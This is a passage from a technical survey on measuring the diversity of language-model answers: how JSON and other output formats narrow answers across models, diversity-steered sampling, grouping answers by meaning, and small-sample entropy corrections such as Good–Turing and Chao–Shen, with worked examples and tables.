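Researchers often ask for answers in JSON, a data format, so that software can easily extract them. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, tested whether this request affects the answer. The experiment used 31 prompts from an earlier version of the census: thirty like "Name a tree" and the single prompt "Pick a word". Each of 44 models answered each prompt four times in each format, with a requested temperature of 1 and no system prompt. In plain chat, the prompt ended by asking for one word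 only. For the other formats, Parikh replaced that sentence with a request for JSON, XML, YAML, CSV or an answer in square brackets, but nothing forced the models to comply.

The main measure was answer-choice surprisal, which is how improbable a model's answer is, in bits, given the other models' answers in the same format. It averaged 1.80 bits in plain chat.

| Format | Change in average surprisal (bits) | "Serendipity" as share of answers to "Pick a word" | Different answers per model, as share of samples |
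|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | – | 41% | 0.42 |
| JSON | −0.22 | 64% | 0.39 |
| XML | −0.23 | 59% | 0.40 |
| YAML | −0.09 | 65% | 0.42 |
| CSV | −0.09 | 52% | 0.43 |
| Square brackets | +0.13 | 41% | 0.43 |

JSON also reduced the number of distinct words offered for "Pick a word", from 52 to 36. The format mostly strengthened existing favourites. The top answer stayed the same for 28 of the 31 prompts, and the other three had weak favourites to begin with. For example, butterfly replaced ant as the top insect.

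The changes for JSON and XML were statistically significant over the whole set of prompts, but those for YAML and CSV were not. Parikh suggests that training models to use tools, which involves a lot of JSON and XML, explains most of the difference. Such training can't easily explain all of it, since YAML concentrated the answers to "Pick a word" as much as JSON did.

Square brackets had a significant effect in the opposite direction, making answers less alike across models. Parikh guesses that an empty bracket looks like a fill-in-the-blank game and invites playful answers, but the experiment doesn't test this. Some models copied the placeholder, replying "[city]" when asked for a city. When Parikh removed those replies, the effect shrank from 0.16 to 0.13 bits. Formatting failures also affected the CSV results. One model, Granite, produced valid CSV only about 1% of the time, which at first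 made it seem far more original than it was. The surprisal changes in the table therefore include only models that used the requested format at least 90% of the time.

The last column of the table matters most for a study of one model. On average, a model gave about 1.7 different answers in four attempts in plain chat and 1.6 in JSON. Variety fell mainly across models, as they moved towards the same answers. A few individual models also gave less varied answers in JSON. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, went from 2.2 different answers per prompt to 1.7.

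Four samples are too few to distinguish a firm habit from chance, so Parikh retested the 144 cases in which a model kept giving an answer that was not the most common one overall. Each prompt was repeated 20 more times in plain chat and 20 more in JSON, all in one run. The habits were mostly real, and the median probability of the habitual answer in chat was 0.90. JSON significantly shifted the answers in 76 of the 144 cases (53%), mostly towards the most common answer overall. When asked for a fruit, GPT-5.6 Terra answered mango in all 20 chat samples and apple in all 20 JSON samples. JSON also created new habits. When asked for a colour, Claude Fable 5 never answered cerulean in chat but always did in JSON. The 53% applies only to cases chosen because the model's answer was unusual, so the share over all prompts could well be lower.

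Some providers can also enforce a format by restricting what the decoder may output. Parikh measured average surprisal on the 36 models that supported this. It was 1.79 bits in plain chat, 1.56 when the prompt requested JSON, and 1.53 when the provider also enforced it, so nearly all of the drop came from the request. The comparison is a little rough because some gateways simulate enforcement without restricting the decoder.

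Parikh tried only one wording for each format, so part of the effect might come from the wording rather than the format. Every prompt also had many acceptable answers, so Parikh did not test whether JSON changes the spread on questions with a single right answer, though the format might sway a model just as easily when it is unsure between two answers. It is safer to use one format for every model and question, and to avoid comparing entropy measured in JSON with entropy measured in chat.

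### Steering towards new answers

Ordinary sampling is wasteful when one answer dominates, because most requests return it again. Park and Cho developed *diversity-steered sampling*, which discourages the model from repeating itself. Before the decoder draws each token, a small language model estimates how similar the unfinished answer would be in meaning to each earlier answer. The method then lowers the token's score:

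log q = log p − λE

Here p is the model's own probability for the token, E is the similarity (from 0 to 1) to the closest earlier answer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Rescaling makes the new probabilities q add up to 1. With λ = 2 and E = 0.9, the penalty cuts a token's probability to about a sixth of p before rescaling.

The answers now come from q, so their frequencies no longer estimate the model's distribution. To correct for this, each answer gets a weight, w = p/q, where p and q are now the probabilities of the whole answer. Dividing each weight by the total of all the weights gives the estimated shares. Suppose that a model asked to name a tree has the probabilities in the second column below, and that steering changes them to those in the third:

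| Answer | Model (p) | Steered (q) | Count in ten answers | Weight of each (p/q) | Total weight | Reweighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | 0.80 | 0.40 | 4 | 2.00 | 8.0 | 0.80 |
| Pine | 0.15 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| Yew | 0.05 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The raw counts give an entropy of 1.09 nats, and the reweighted shares give the correct 0.61. The example assumes that the counts match q exactly and that q stays fixed. In a real run, the counts vary by chance, and q changes after every answer because there is one more answer to avoid.

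Reweighting can let a few answers with large weights dominate the estimate. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is 5.9 here. By this measure, the ten steered answers estimate an average about as well as six ordinary ones would, even though they are more likely to include yew. Park and Cho report that their effective sample size stayed above 40% of the 16 answers they collected.

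The correction is essential because steering can produce nonsense. When Park and Cho asked Llama 3 8B for one way to measure the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe expands, eight ordinary answers covered two methods. Eight steered answers added a third valid method, based on the cosmic microwave background, but four were nonsensical. Without weights, the entropy is 0.56 nats for the ordinary answers and 1.91 nats for the steered ones. Most of that increase comes from the steering and is weak evidence of what the model knows.

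With the correction, steering helped detect errors. On TriviaQA, AUROC for Llama 3 8B rose from 0.79 with ordinary sampling to 0.84, and on CoQA from 0.68 to 0.77. None of the models had more than 13 billion parameters, so the gains may differ for current models. The method is also slow because it can't start an answer until the previous one is finished.

Steering and reweighting both need the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Prompting for alternatives can also produce new answers and works with any model, but p and q are then unknown, so the answers can't be reweighted to recover the original distribution.

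## Grouping answers by meaning

A model can word the same answer in many ways. Suppose that ten requests to "Name a moon of Saturn" return the answers in the first column below. No two strings are identical, so the entropy over exact wordings is 2.30 nats, as high as if the model had named ten different moons. A person would sort the answers by meaning into five groups: Titan five times, Enceladus twice, and Mimas, Rhea and Europa once each. The entropy over these groups is 1.36 nats.

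| Raw answer | Lower case, no punctuation | Last word only | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titan | titan | titan | Titan |
| Titan. | titan | titan | Titan |
| titan | titan | titan | Titan |
| One moon of Saturn is Titan. | one moon of saturn is titan | titan | Titan |
| Titan, Saturn's largest moon | titan saturns largest moon | moon | Titan |
| Enceladus | enceladus | enceladus | Enceladus |
| Enceladus! | enceladus | enceladus | Enceladus |
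| Mimas | mimas | mimas | Mimas |
| Rhea | rhea | rhea | Rhea |
| Europa | europa | europa | Europa |
| **Entropy: 2.30** | **1.83** | **1.61** | **1.36** |

Europa orbits Jupiter, so that answer is wrong, but it still counts as a category. Grouping only identifies which answers mean the same thing, and checking whether they are correct is a separate step.

### Exact match after normalisation

The simplest method is to normalise each answer by removing superficial differences, such as capitals and punctuation, and then count identical strings as one category. In the table, this merges three of the Titans and both mentions of Enceladus. Most researchers who study uncertainty, including McCabe and colleagues, use more elaborate methods, but Parikh relied on normalisation for the whole one-word census. Parikh's rules also keep only the last word of a reply, merge plurals with singulars, and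 merge spelling variants such as "T-rex" and "tyrannosaurus".

Keeping only the last word of each answer correctly extracts "Titan" from "One moon of Saturn is Titan." but reduces "Titan, Saturn's largest moon" to "moon". This one error raises the measured entropy by 18%, from 1.36 to 1.61 nats, although the model's answers haven't changed.

Such failures are rare when the prompt asks for one word. In the census, 99.5% of replies yielded a usable answer. Exact matching also lets anyone check why two answers did or didn't match, and it ignores differences in style. In a pilot with free-form answers, Parikh tried a measure based on embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers, and ERNIE 4.5 scored as the model with the most unusual content. The difference came from long-winded replies and formatting. When limited to one word, ERNIE's answers were more conventional than most.

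However, asking for one word can change the answer itself. It made little difference for trees, where oak was the most common answer with or without the instruction, but the most common painter changed from Vincent van Gogh to Picasso, presumably because "Picasso" is a natural one-word name.

Normalisation also can't match a synonym that nobody has listed, such as "Saturn VI", the formal designation of Titan. It can even merge answers with different meanings, since removing punctuation turns "1.5" into "15".

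### Two-way entailment

One text entails another if it implies it. Kuhn and colleagues put two answers in the same category only if each entails the other. Both directions matter because "Titan and Rhea" implies "Titan", but "Titan" doesn't imply "Titan and Rhea". The procedure is:

1. Start a category with the first answer.
2. Compare the next answer with those already grouped. For each direction, a classifier returns "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction".
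3. If both directions come back as entailment, add the answer to that category. Otherwise, start a new one.
4. Continue until every answer has a category.

The classifier can be a small network trained on pairs of sentences to judge whether one entails the other, a task known as natural language inference. It can also be a general language model that is given the question and both answers and asked whether one answer entails the other. Ten answers make 45 pairs, so checking every pair in both directions takes 90 classifications.

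A classifier can judge that answer A matches B and B matches C but that A does not match C, even though real equivalence is transitive. Because the procedure never revisits an earlier decision, the categories can then depend on the order in which it processes the answers.

Extra detail also makes grouping difficult. Strictly, "Titan" doesn't imply "Titan, Saturn's largest moon", because the longer answer adds a claim about size. A strict classifier would put the two answers in separate groups, giving an entropy of 1.61 nats, while a lenient one would group them together, giving 1.36.

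This probably matters more as answers get longer. In *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025) measured a rank correlation of 0.83 between the average length of Llama 3.1 8B's answers and the number of categories that entailment produced. In the extreme case, every answer becomes its own category, so ten answers always give an entropy of 2.30 nats and the measure can't distinguish one question from another.

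### Clustering embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A clustering algorithm then groups vectors that lie close together. This method avoids classifying every pair of answers, since the embedding model processes each answer only once.

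The weakness is that related answers can differ in meaning. "Mimas" and "Rhea" are both short names of moons of Saturn, so their vectors may be close even though the answers are different. The result therefore depends heavily on how close two vectors must be for their answers to count as the same.

### How well the methods match a person's groupings

McCabe and colleagues compared both approaches with one person's groupings of GPT-4o-mini's answers to POTATO, their set of questions with many valid answers. For embeddings, they used an algorithm called DBSCAN, which links answers within a chosen radius, and a variant, HDBSCAN, which needs no fixed radius. These are the results for questions on which the person found more than one category:

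| Method | Pairwise agreement | Fowlkes–Mallows index | Normalised mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, language model | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Entailment, trained classifier | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.075 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
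| Embeddings, HDBSCAN | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.52 |

Pairwise agreement is the share of answer pairs on which the method and the person agree about whether the two answers belong together. The Fowlkes–Mallows index uses only pairs that at least one of them grouped together. It is the geometric mean of the share of the method's grouped pairs that the person also grouped and the share of the person's grouped pairs that the method also grouped. Normalised mutual information measures how much one grouping reveals about the other, on a scale from 0 to 1.

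McCabe and colleagues concluded that entailment does best by most measures, and they chose the trained classifier because it takes little compute. But embeddings with a radius of 0.05 or 0.075 came very close, and did slightly better on the Fowlkes–Mallows index. Choosing the radius is the greater problem with embeddings. At 0.15, mutual information fell to 0.27, and without a person's groupings to compare against, the researchers would have had no obvious way to tell that this radius was a poor choice.

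Agreement of 85% can still leave substantial errors in the entropy, as the moon example shows. Splitting off one Titan wrongly separates four of the 45 pairs, which leaves agreement at 91% but makes the entropy 18% too high. Wrongly merging Mimas and Rhea would affect just one pair and lower the entropy from 1.36 to 1.22. Over many questions, the two kinds of error may partly cancel, but they would still distort the results for individual questions.

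On questions where the person put all the answers in one category, the trained classifier still separated about 11% of pairs, and the language model about 20%. These false splits make the model being measured look less certain than it is. A small sample usually makes it look more certain, because the sample misses rare categories. The next section gives a correction for missing categories, but applying only that correction could make an estimate worse if the grouping already splits too much.

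All of these figures rest on one person's judgment, so they don't show how much people agree with each other. The answers also came from a single model. For 20 questions with ten answers each, two people could group all 200 answers by hand, which would be more trustworthy than any of the methods in the table.

### A newer embedding method

Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, tried to make groups of answers based on embeddings more reliable. They attach the question to each answer before embedding it, so that a bare "London" has context, and they convert the text to lowercase and remove articles. They then run the K-medoids algorithm with different numbers of groups, starting from two. Each group is represented by one of its answers, the *medoid*, so a reader can see what the group is about. The method rejects groupings in which any group is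 too loose, then chooses among the rest by comparing the spread within groups with the distance between them.

The resulting entropy had the best AUROC, or tied for it, in 15 of 20 combinations of model and question set. The gains were often small. For example, AUROC for Falcon 7B on TriviaQA was 0.796, compared with 0.791 for semantic entropy with entailment.

These results are weak evidence that the groups match meaning. Raveendran and colleagues didn't compare the groups with human groupings, and they tuned two thresholds for each combination to maximise AUROC. This tuning favours groups that help predict errors, even if a person wouldn't group the answers that way. As they describe it, the search allows a single group only if the embeddings are virtually identical. Ten clearly different paraphrases of "Titan" would therefore end up in at least two groups, and the entropy would be positive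 when it should be zero. They tested only older models with about 7 billion parameters, so the small gains may not carry over to current models.

### Graded similarity instead of groups

All the methods so far make a yes-or-no decision about each pair of answers, so "Granny Smith" and "house" count as equally different from "apple". In *Kernel Language Entropy*, Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues use this example to argue for measuring degrees of similarity. Semantic entropy is the same for two models that each spread their answers evenly over three categories, even if one model's categories are close in meaning and the other's are unrelated.

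Kernel Language Entropy (KLE) puts the similarities between answers into a matrix, scales it so that its diagonal adds up to 1, and computes −Σ λ ln λ from its eigenvalues λ. The eigenvalues show how the answers spread over independent directions of meaning. For two answers with similarity s, the matrix is

½ × [1, s; s, 1]

and its eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If s = 0, both are 0.5 and the result is 0.69 nats, the usual entropy of two different answers. If s = 1, the result is 0, as for two identical answers. A similarity of 0.8 gives 0.33. With similarities of only 0 and 1 that follow the categories, KLE equals semantic entropy, so the ten moons would again give 1.36.

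Nikitin and colleagues run an entailment classifier on each pair of answers in both directions. Each direction scores 1 for entailment, ½ for neutral and 0 for contradiction, and the sum of the two scores sets the strength of the link between the answers. A formula from the physics of heat then spreads similarity along the links, so two answers can count as related through a third. This version had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in 72% of 60 combinations of model and question set.

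Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy (SNNE), from Nguyen and colleagues, does without both groups and eigenvalues:

SNNE = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln Σⱼ exp(f(aᵢ, aⱼ) / τ)

Here f is the similarity of two answers and τ is a scale setting. The exponential gives the most weight to an answer's closest neighbours, which limits the effect of a few odd answers. With a particular f that ignores all differences within a category and all similarities between categories, SNNE reduces to ordinary semantic entropy.

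Graded measures are most useful for long answers, which rarely match exactly, but they are harder to interpret. An entropy of 1.36 nats comes from a list of five categories and their counts, which anyone can inspect and dispute. A KLE value depends on the formula for spreading similarity and is computed from eigenvalues that can correspond to mixtures of answers. Nikitin and colleagues also offer a version that compares categories instead of single answers. It is easier to interpret but did less well in their tests.

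SNNE has no natural zero. If f runs from 0 to 1 and τ is 1, ten identical answers score −3.30 and ten completely different ones score −2.46. The moon answers would score −2.72 if f were 1 within each category and 0 between categories. These scores can rank questions by uncertainty, but a single score is hard to interpret on its own.

Similarity can also be misleading on factual questions. McCabe and colleagues ran SNNE with ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences that Nguyen and colleagues had found to work best. By this measure, "Titan is a moon of Saturn" and "Rhea is a moon of Saturn" have a similarity of 0.83, whereas "Titan is a moon of Saturn" and "Titan" have a similarity of only 0.29. For short answers, it seems better to start by grouping them by meaning and use graded measures as an additional check.

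### The dispute over sameness across models

Embedding similarity is also central to a dispute about whether different models give much the same answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to a request was above 0.8. The average similarity between responses from different models was 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. For comparison, responses to unrelated requests had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2.

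Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this comparison is too easy. Two responses to the same request share a topic, a language and usually a format, so they will be far more alike than responses to unrelated requests, even if their ideas differ. A fairer baseline is pairs of responses to the same request that express different ideas, such as one that describes time as a river and another that describes it as a thief.

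They built this baseline from Jiang and colleagues' own data in two ways. Among pairs of responses with different ideas, 20% had a similarity above 0.8 when Claude Fable 5 labelled the idea in each response, and 32% did when a clustering algorithm separated the ideas. The median similarity was about 0.7 with both methods, so a similarity of 0.7 or 0.8 doesn't show that two responses contain the same idea.

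Some sameness remained. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of same-request pairs had a similarity above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase diversity. That is 1.9 to 3.1 times the rate for different-idea pairs. The ratio is rough because they call these "response pairs" but describe averaging similarity over each request's responses before counting. People might well favour the river too, but there is no human baseline to check this against. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one, but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

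The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Jiang and colleagues say that their unrelated pairs are "not a matched baseline" and that embeddings may miss some creative variation. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute a description of the metaphors about time as two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver", but they don't dispute that responses concentrate on a few ideas.

The number of clusters depends greatly on the method. In the same 2,150 metaphors from 43 models, one algorithm found at least 42 groups, another found five, and a third found four. Claude Fable 5, reading only the text, found 144 different comparisons, but the river appeared in 90.2% of responses and weaving in only 3.3%. These labels contradict the two-cluster description, but they show very strong agreement on one idea. Some of the rare comparisons came from responses that offered several metaphors at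 once, which is another reason to ask for a single answer.

Evidence that doesn't rely on embeddings also suggests that models give similar answers. In Parikh's census, which matched words exactly, 95% of all answers to "Name a tree" from 105 models were "oak". It seems safe to conclude that models often converge, but not to infer how much from an embedding threshold.

Researchers who group answers with embeddings can also use the baseline from Schaeffer and colleagues to test a threshold before settling on it. They can take pairs of answers to the same question that people judge to be different and count how many the threshold would treat as the same. If it treats "Mimas" and "Rhea" as the same, it is too loose for that question.

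## Estimating variety from a few answers

Grouping the answers to a question gives a short list of counts, such as 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1 for ten answers about the moons of Saturn. Entropy computed directly from these counts usually underestimates the entropy of the model's answer distribution, which may include other moons that the ten requests missed. Statisticians have corrections for this, several of which come from ecology, where surveys of animals also miss rare species. The corrections reduce the error on average, but they can be far off for a single question.

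### Two forms of semantic entropy

In their 2023 paper on semantic entropy, Kuhn and colleagues apply the entropy formula to p(c), the total probability of all strings in category c. Researchers can estimate p(c) either from the model's own probabilities or from counts.

The weighted form needs access to the token probabilities, which give the probability of each sampled string. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The first two strings mean the same thing, so their category has probability 0.9. The semantic entropy is 0.33 nats, against 0.94 for the exact strings. (The paper prints 0.16 and 0.31, which are these values divided by the number of categories or strings.)

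In practice, the sum covers only the sampled strings, so their probabilities rarely add up to 1. Farquhar and colleagues divide each category's total by the sum of the totals for all observed categories. A string sampled several times should be counted only once, since its probability already reflects how often it appears.

Farquhar and colleagues also changed the formula. The 2023 paper averages −ln p over the observed categories, counting each category once. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, this gives 1.20 nats, which exceeds the maximum entropy for two categories, 0.69. The 2024 version weights each category by its probability and gives the correct 0.33. In a blog post about the later paper, Farquhar and colleagues report that the new formula worked much better in practice, although they say that the two formulas should have the same expected value. The expected values would match if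 the average ran over sampled answers, but not if it counts each category once.

Long answers cause a further problem because every extra token lowers a string's probability. A four-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.5 has a total probability of about 0.06. Farquhar and colleagues therefore use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.5 for this answer, the same as for a single such token. They acknowledge that this "length normalisation" has little theoretical justification. The resulting weights are also no longer true probabilities.

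The count-based form, called *discrete* semantic entropy, sets p(c) to the share of sampled answers in category c. It needs only the text of the answers, so it works with any commercial model. Farquhar and colleagues added it because GPT-4's token probabilities were not available at the time. If ten answers to the question about France include "London" twice, the discrete estimate is 0.50 nats. The weighted estimate is still 0.33 if both wordings of "Paris" also appear. If "London" never appears, both estimates are zero.

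The choice between the two forms seems to matter little. McCabe and colleagues compared the category probabilities from the two forms for five models on four question sets, and the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between them was never above 0.018 nats. The weighted form was better when a very rare answer appeared in a small sample, because the answer's low probability limited its influence. Otherwise, it underestimated entropy much as the counts did.

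### Why the estimate is too low

Discrete semantic entropy is a *plug-in estimate*, meaning that it treats the frequencies in the sample as the true probabilities. A category that doesn't appear in the sample gets a probability of zero. The estimate from ten answers also can't exceed ln 10 = 2.30 nats, however varied the model is. If a model chooses evenly among 20 answers, its true entropy is 3.00 nats, but the plug-in estimate from ten answers averages only 2.01.

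Entropy estimates from small samples can be too low even when no category is missing. If a model is evenly split between two answers, a sample of ten nearly always includes both, but usually in uneven numbers, so the average estimate is 0.64 nats instead of the true 0.69.

Verdú (2019), in *Empirical Estimation of Information Measures*, a survey of the field, explains why this happens for every distribution except one with a single possible answer. Write p for the true probabilities and p̂ for the frequencies in a sample. Because p̂ equals p on average,

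H(p) − average of H(p̂) = average of KL(p̂ ‖ p)

The right-hand side is positive unless every sample matches the true probabilities exactly, so the estimate is too low on average, although the estimate from a single sample can be too high.

Rare answers make the error worse because their share of the entropy is larger than their share of the probability. Suppose a model names Titan 90% of the time and each of ten other moons 1% of the time. The ten rare moons together have 10% of the probability but account for 83% of the 0.56 nats of entropy. A typical sample of ten answers contains just one of them.

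A small sample can miss categories of answers even when there are few of them. McCabe and colleagues consider a model whose second most common category is half as likely as the most common, the third is a third as likely, and so on. With five categories, a sample of ten answers misses one category on average.

Averaging over more questions doesn't remove the bias. If the estimate is 0.3 nats too low on a typical question, the average over a thousand questions will also be about 0.3 nats too low. The bias also depends on the number of answers, so comparing entropies from different sample sizes is misleading. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers for most of their experiments but four per question when checking claims in biographies, which lowers the highest possible estimate from 2.30 to 1.39 nats.

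Statistical corrections also cannot recover answers that the sampling settings exclude. Farquhar and colleagues sampled only from the 50 most likely tokens at each step, with a top-p limit of 0.9, so their samples could never contain an answer that required a discarded token.

### How much probability the sample missed

*Sample coverage* is the total probability of the categories already in the sample. If a model names Titan half the time and Enceladus a quarter of the time, a sample containing only these two has a coverage of 0.75, and the next answer has a 25% chance of being something new.

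The true probabilities are unknown, but the Good–Turing method estimates coverage from the categories that appear exactly once:

Ĉ = 1 − f₁/n

Here f₁ is the number of these categories, often called singletons, and n is the number of answers. If we remove one answer from the sample, its category will be missing from the remaining answers only if that category is a singleton. This is true for f₁ of the n answers, so f₁/n estimates the chance that another answer will fall in a new category.

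The moon counts 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1 include three singletons, so the estimated coverage is 1 − 3/10 = 0.70. About 30% of the model's further answers should therefore be moons that haven't appeared yet.

It is tempting to convert this into a number of categories. If k categories are visible and they make up a share Ĉ of all the categories, the total is

k/Ĉ = kn/(n − f₁)

For the moons, this gives 5 × 10/7, or about 7.1. But Ĉ is a share of the probability, which equals the share of the categories only if all categories are equally likely. McCabe and colleagues define coverage as the fraction of all possible categories in the sample, which blurs this difference. In the example with Titan at 90% and ten rare moons, a sample with nine Titans and one Rhea covers 91% of the probability but only 2 of the 11 categories. Good–Turing estimates this probability closely, at 0.90, but the formula for the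 number of categories gives 2.2 instead of 11.

Unseen categories tend to be rarer than the ones in the sample, so the formula's estimate is usually too low. Other methods also use f₂, the number of categories that appear exactly twice. A well-known method by the statistician Anne Chao adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the number of observed categories, which gives 9.5 for the moons. This method doesn't work when no category appears exactly twice, which is common in a sample of ten.

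### The Chao–Shen correction

Chao and Tsung-Jen Shen also used coverage to correct the entropy. *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator* (2008) explains that their method combines two older ideas.

The first adjustment multiplies each observed frequency by the coverage, which leaves some probability for unseen categories. With a coverage of 0.70, Titan's frequency of 0.50 becomes 0.35, Enceladus's 0.20 becomes 0.14, and each singleton's 0.10 becomes 0.07.

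The other adjustment is Horvitz–Thompson weighting, a technique from survey sampling. A category with probability p appears at least once in n answers with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.07 and n = 10, this is 0.52, so each observed category of that size stands in for about two that the model could have produced. Dividing each category's contribution by its chance of appearing compensates for the missing ones:

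H = −Σ Ĉp̂ ln(Ĉp̂) / [1 − (1 − Ĉp̂)ⁿ]

For the moons, the calculation is:

| Category | Count | Adjusted probability | −p ln p | Chance of appearing | Contribution (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titan | 5 | 0.35 | 0.367 | 0.987 | 0.372 |
| Enceladus | 2 | 0.14 | 0.275 | 0.779 | 0.353 |
| Mimas | 1 | 0.07 | 0.186 | 0.516 | 0.361 |
| Rhea | 1 | 0.07 | 0.186 | 0.516 | 0.361 |
| Europa | 1 | 0.07 | 0.186 | 0.516 | 0.361 |
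| **Total** | 10 | 0.70 | | | **1.81** |

The correction raises the entropy from 1.36 to 1.81 nats. More than half of the corrected value comes from three answers that each appeared once, so a single grouping error can have a large effect.

Horvitz–Thompson weighting leaves some bias in the entropy estimate. It gives unbiased totals when the size of each item is known, as in a survey, but *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) points out that the size of each contribution to entropy depends on the unknown probabilities. No method can be unbiased for every distribution, because for a fixed number of answers, the average of any estimate is a polynomial in the category probabilities, whereas entropy contains logarithms.

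Vu, Yu and Kass (2007), in *Coverage‐adjusted entropy estimation*, proved that the Chao–Shen estimate converges to the true entropy at a rate of 1/log n as the sample grows. They were studying the firing patterns of nerve cells, where the number of possible patterns may be unknown. The guarantee is weak for small samples, since going from ten answers to a hundred only halves 1/log n. But in their simulations, a slightly modified version of the estimate did much better than the plug-in estimate when the number of categories was unknown or infinite.

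### Where the correction fails

These are the results for several possible outcomes of ten requests:

| Counts | Coverage | Estimated categories | Plug-in entropy | Chao–Shen entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.90 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 5, 5 | 1.00 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 5, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0.70 | 7.1 | 1.36 | 1.81 |
| 2, 2, and six singletons | 0.40 | 20 | 2.03 | 3.02 |
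| Ten singletons | 0 | Undefined | 2.30 | Undefined |

The row with six singletons is a typical sample from a model that gives each of 20 answers with equal probability. The true entropy is 3.00 nats, and both corrected estimates are very close to it.

If all ten answers are different, the estimated coverage is zero and the formulas divide by zero. Common software avoids this by counting one fewer singleton, which makes the coverage 0.10 and the entropy 4.82 nats. That entropy estimate comes entirely from the workaround. A model that chooses evenly among 50 answers (3.91 nats) gives ten different ones 38% of the time, and one that chooses evenly among 1,000 (6.91 nats) does so 96% of the time. The entropy is probably well above 2.30 nats, but ten answers are too few to measure it.

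Unanimous samples are probably a more common problem. They contain no singletons, so the estimated coverage is 1 and the corrected entropy stays at zero, even if the sample missed a second answer. Many current models repeat themselves so consistently that unanimous samples may be the usual outcome on short questions.

The 9–1 split shows how much depends on the unknown distribution. These three models could all produce it:

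| True probabilities | Chance of nine common answers and one rare one | True entropy | Plug-in | Chao–Shen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.01 | 9% | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 0.90, 0.10 | 39% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 0.90, and ten answers at 0.01 each | 39% | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.53 |

The correction is about nine times too high in the first case, too high in the second, and nearly right in the third. We can't tell from the counts which case applies.

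Reducing the bias can increase the total error. For the model with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, the plug-in estimate averages 0.27 nats over many samples and the Chao–Shen estimate averages 0.35, which is closer to the true value of 0.33. But individual Chao–Shen estimates vary more, so their mean squared error, which combines bias with random variation, is 0.068, compared with 0.049 for the plug-in estimate.

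Pinchas, Ben-Gal and Painsky (2024) compared 21 methods in *A Comparative Analysis of Discrete Entropy Estimators for Large-Alphabet Problems* and found a similar pattern. When one outcome dominated, the plug-in estimate did about as well as most of the corrections, including Chao–Shen. When the probabilities were more even, the plug-in estimate was clearly too low and other methods did much better. No method was always best, but one called NSB, which averages over many possible distributions, did consistently well. The comparison used up to 10,000 samples from distributions with as many as 100,000 categories, so its rankings may not apply to ten answers.

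### The hybrid estimator

McCabe and colleagues designed a *hybrid* estimator to deal with two of these weaknesses. It combines the Good–Turing estimate of the number of categories with a second measure, U, which does not require sorting answers into strict groups.

U is calculated from a network that links every pair of answers. An entailment classifier sets the strength of each link, from 0 for unrelated answers to 1 for answers that imply each other. U is the sum of max(0, 1 − λ) over the eigenvalues λ of the network's normalised Laplacian, a matrix that describes its links. For two answers with similarity s, U equals 2/(1 + s), so it is 2 for unrelated answers, 1.33 for a similarity of 0.5 and 1 for equivalent answers. If the answers fall into perfectly separate groups, U equals the number of groups.

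The hybrid method estimates the number of categories as the larger of U and the Good–Turing number, or as U if every answer is a singleton. It then replaces Ĉ in the Chao–Shen formula with k divided by this estimate. For the moons, with perfect grouping, U is 5 and the Good–Turing number is 7.1, so the method uses 7.1 and gives the same entropy as Chao–Shen, 1.81 nats.

With ten unrelated answers, U is 10 and the hybrid entropy is 3.54 nats, compared with 4.82 from the software workaround. The hybrid estimate avoids dividing by zero, but U can't exceed the number of answers, so it gives no information about how many categories are missing.

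The hybrid can also give a positive entropy when all the answers are in one category. Suppose the classifier gives every pair of ten paraphrases a similarity of 0.8. U is then 1.22, and the hybrid entropy is 0.16 nats instead of zero. This could be useful if the paraphrases differ slightly in meaning, but the classifier could equally be giving lower scores just because the wording differs.

### How accurate the estimates were

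McCabe and colleagues tested the three methods on five models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters and four question sets. These were HotpotQA, BioASQ, their own POTATO set, and SQuAD 2.0, a set of reading questions based on Wikipedia. They estimated the entropy from ten answers and compared it with a reference value, the weighted semantic entropy of 100 answers. These are some of the mean squared errors:

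| Question set | Model | Plug-in | Chao–Shen | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Gemma 3 12B | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| HotpotQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Mistral 7B | 1.37 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
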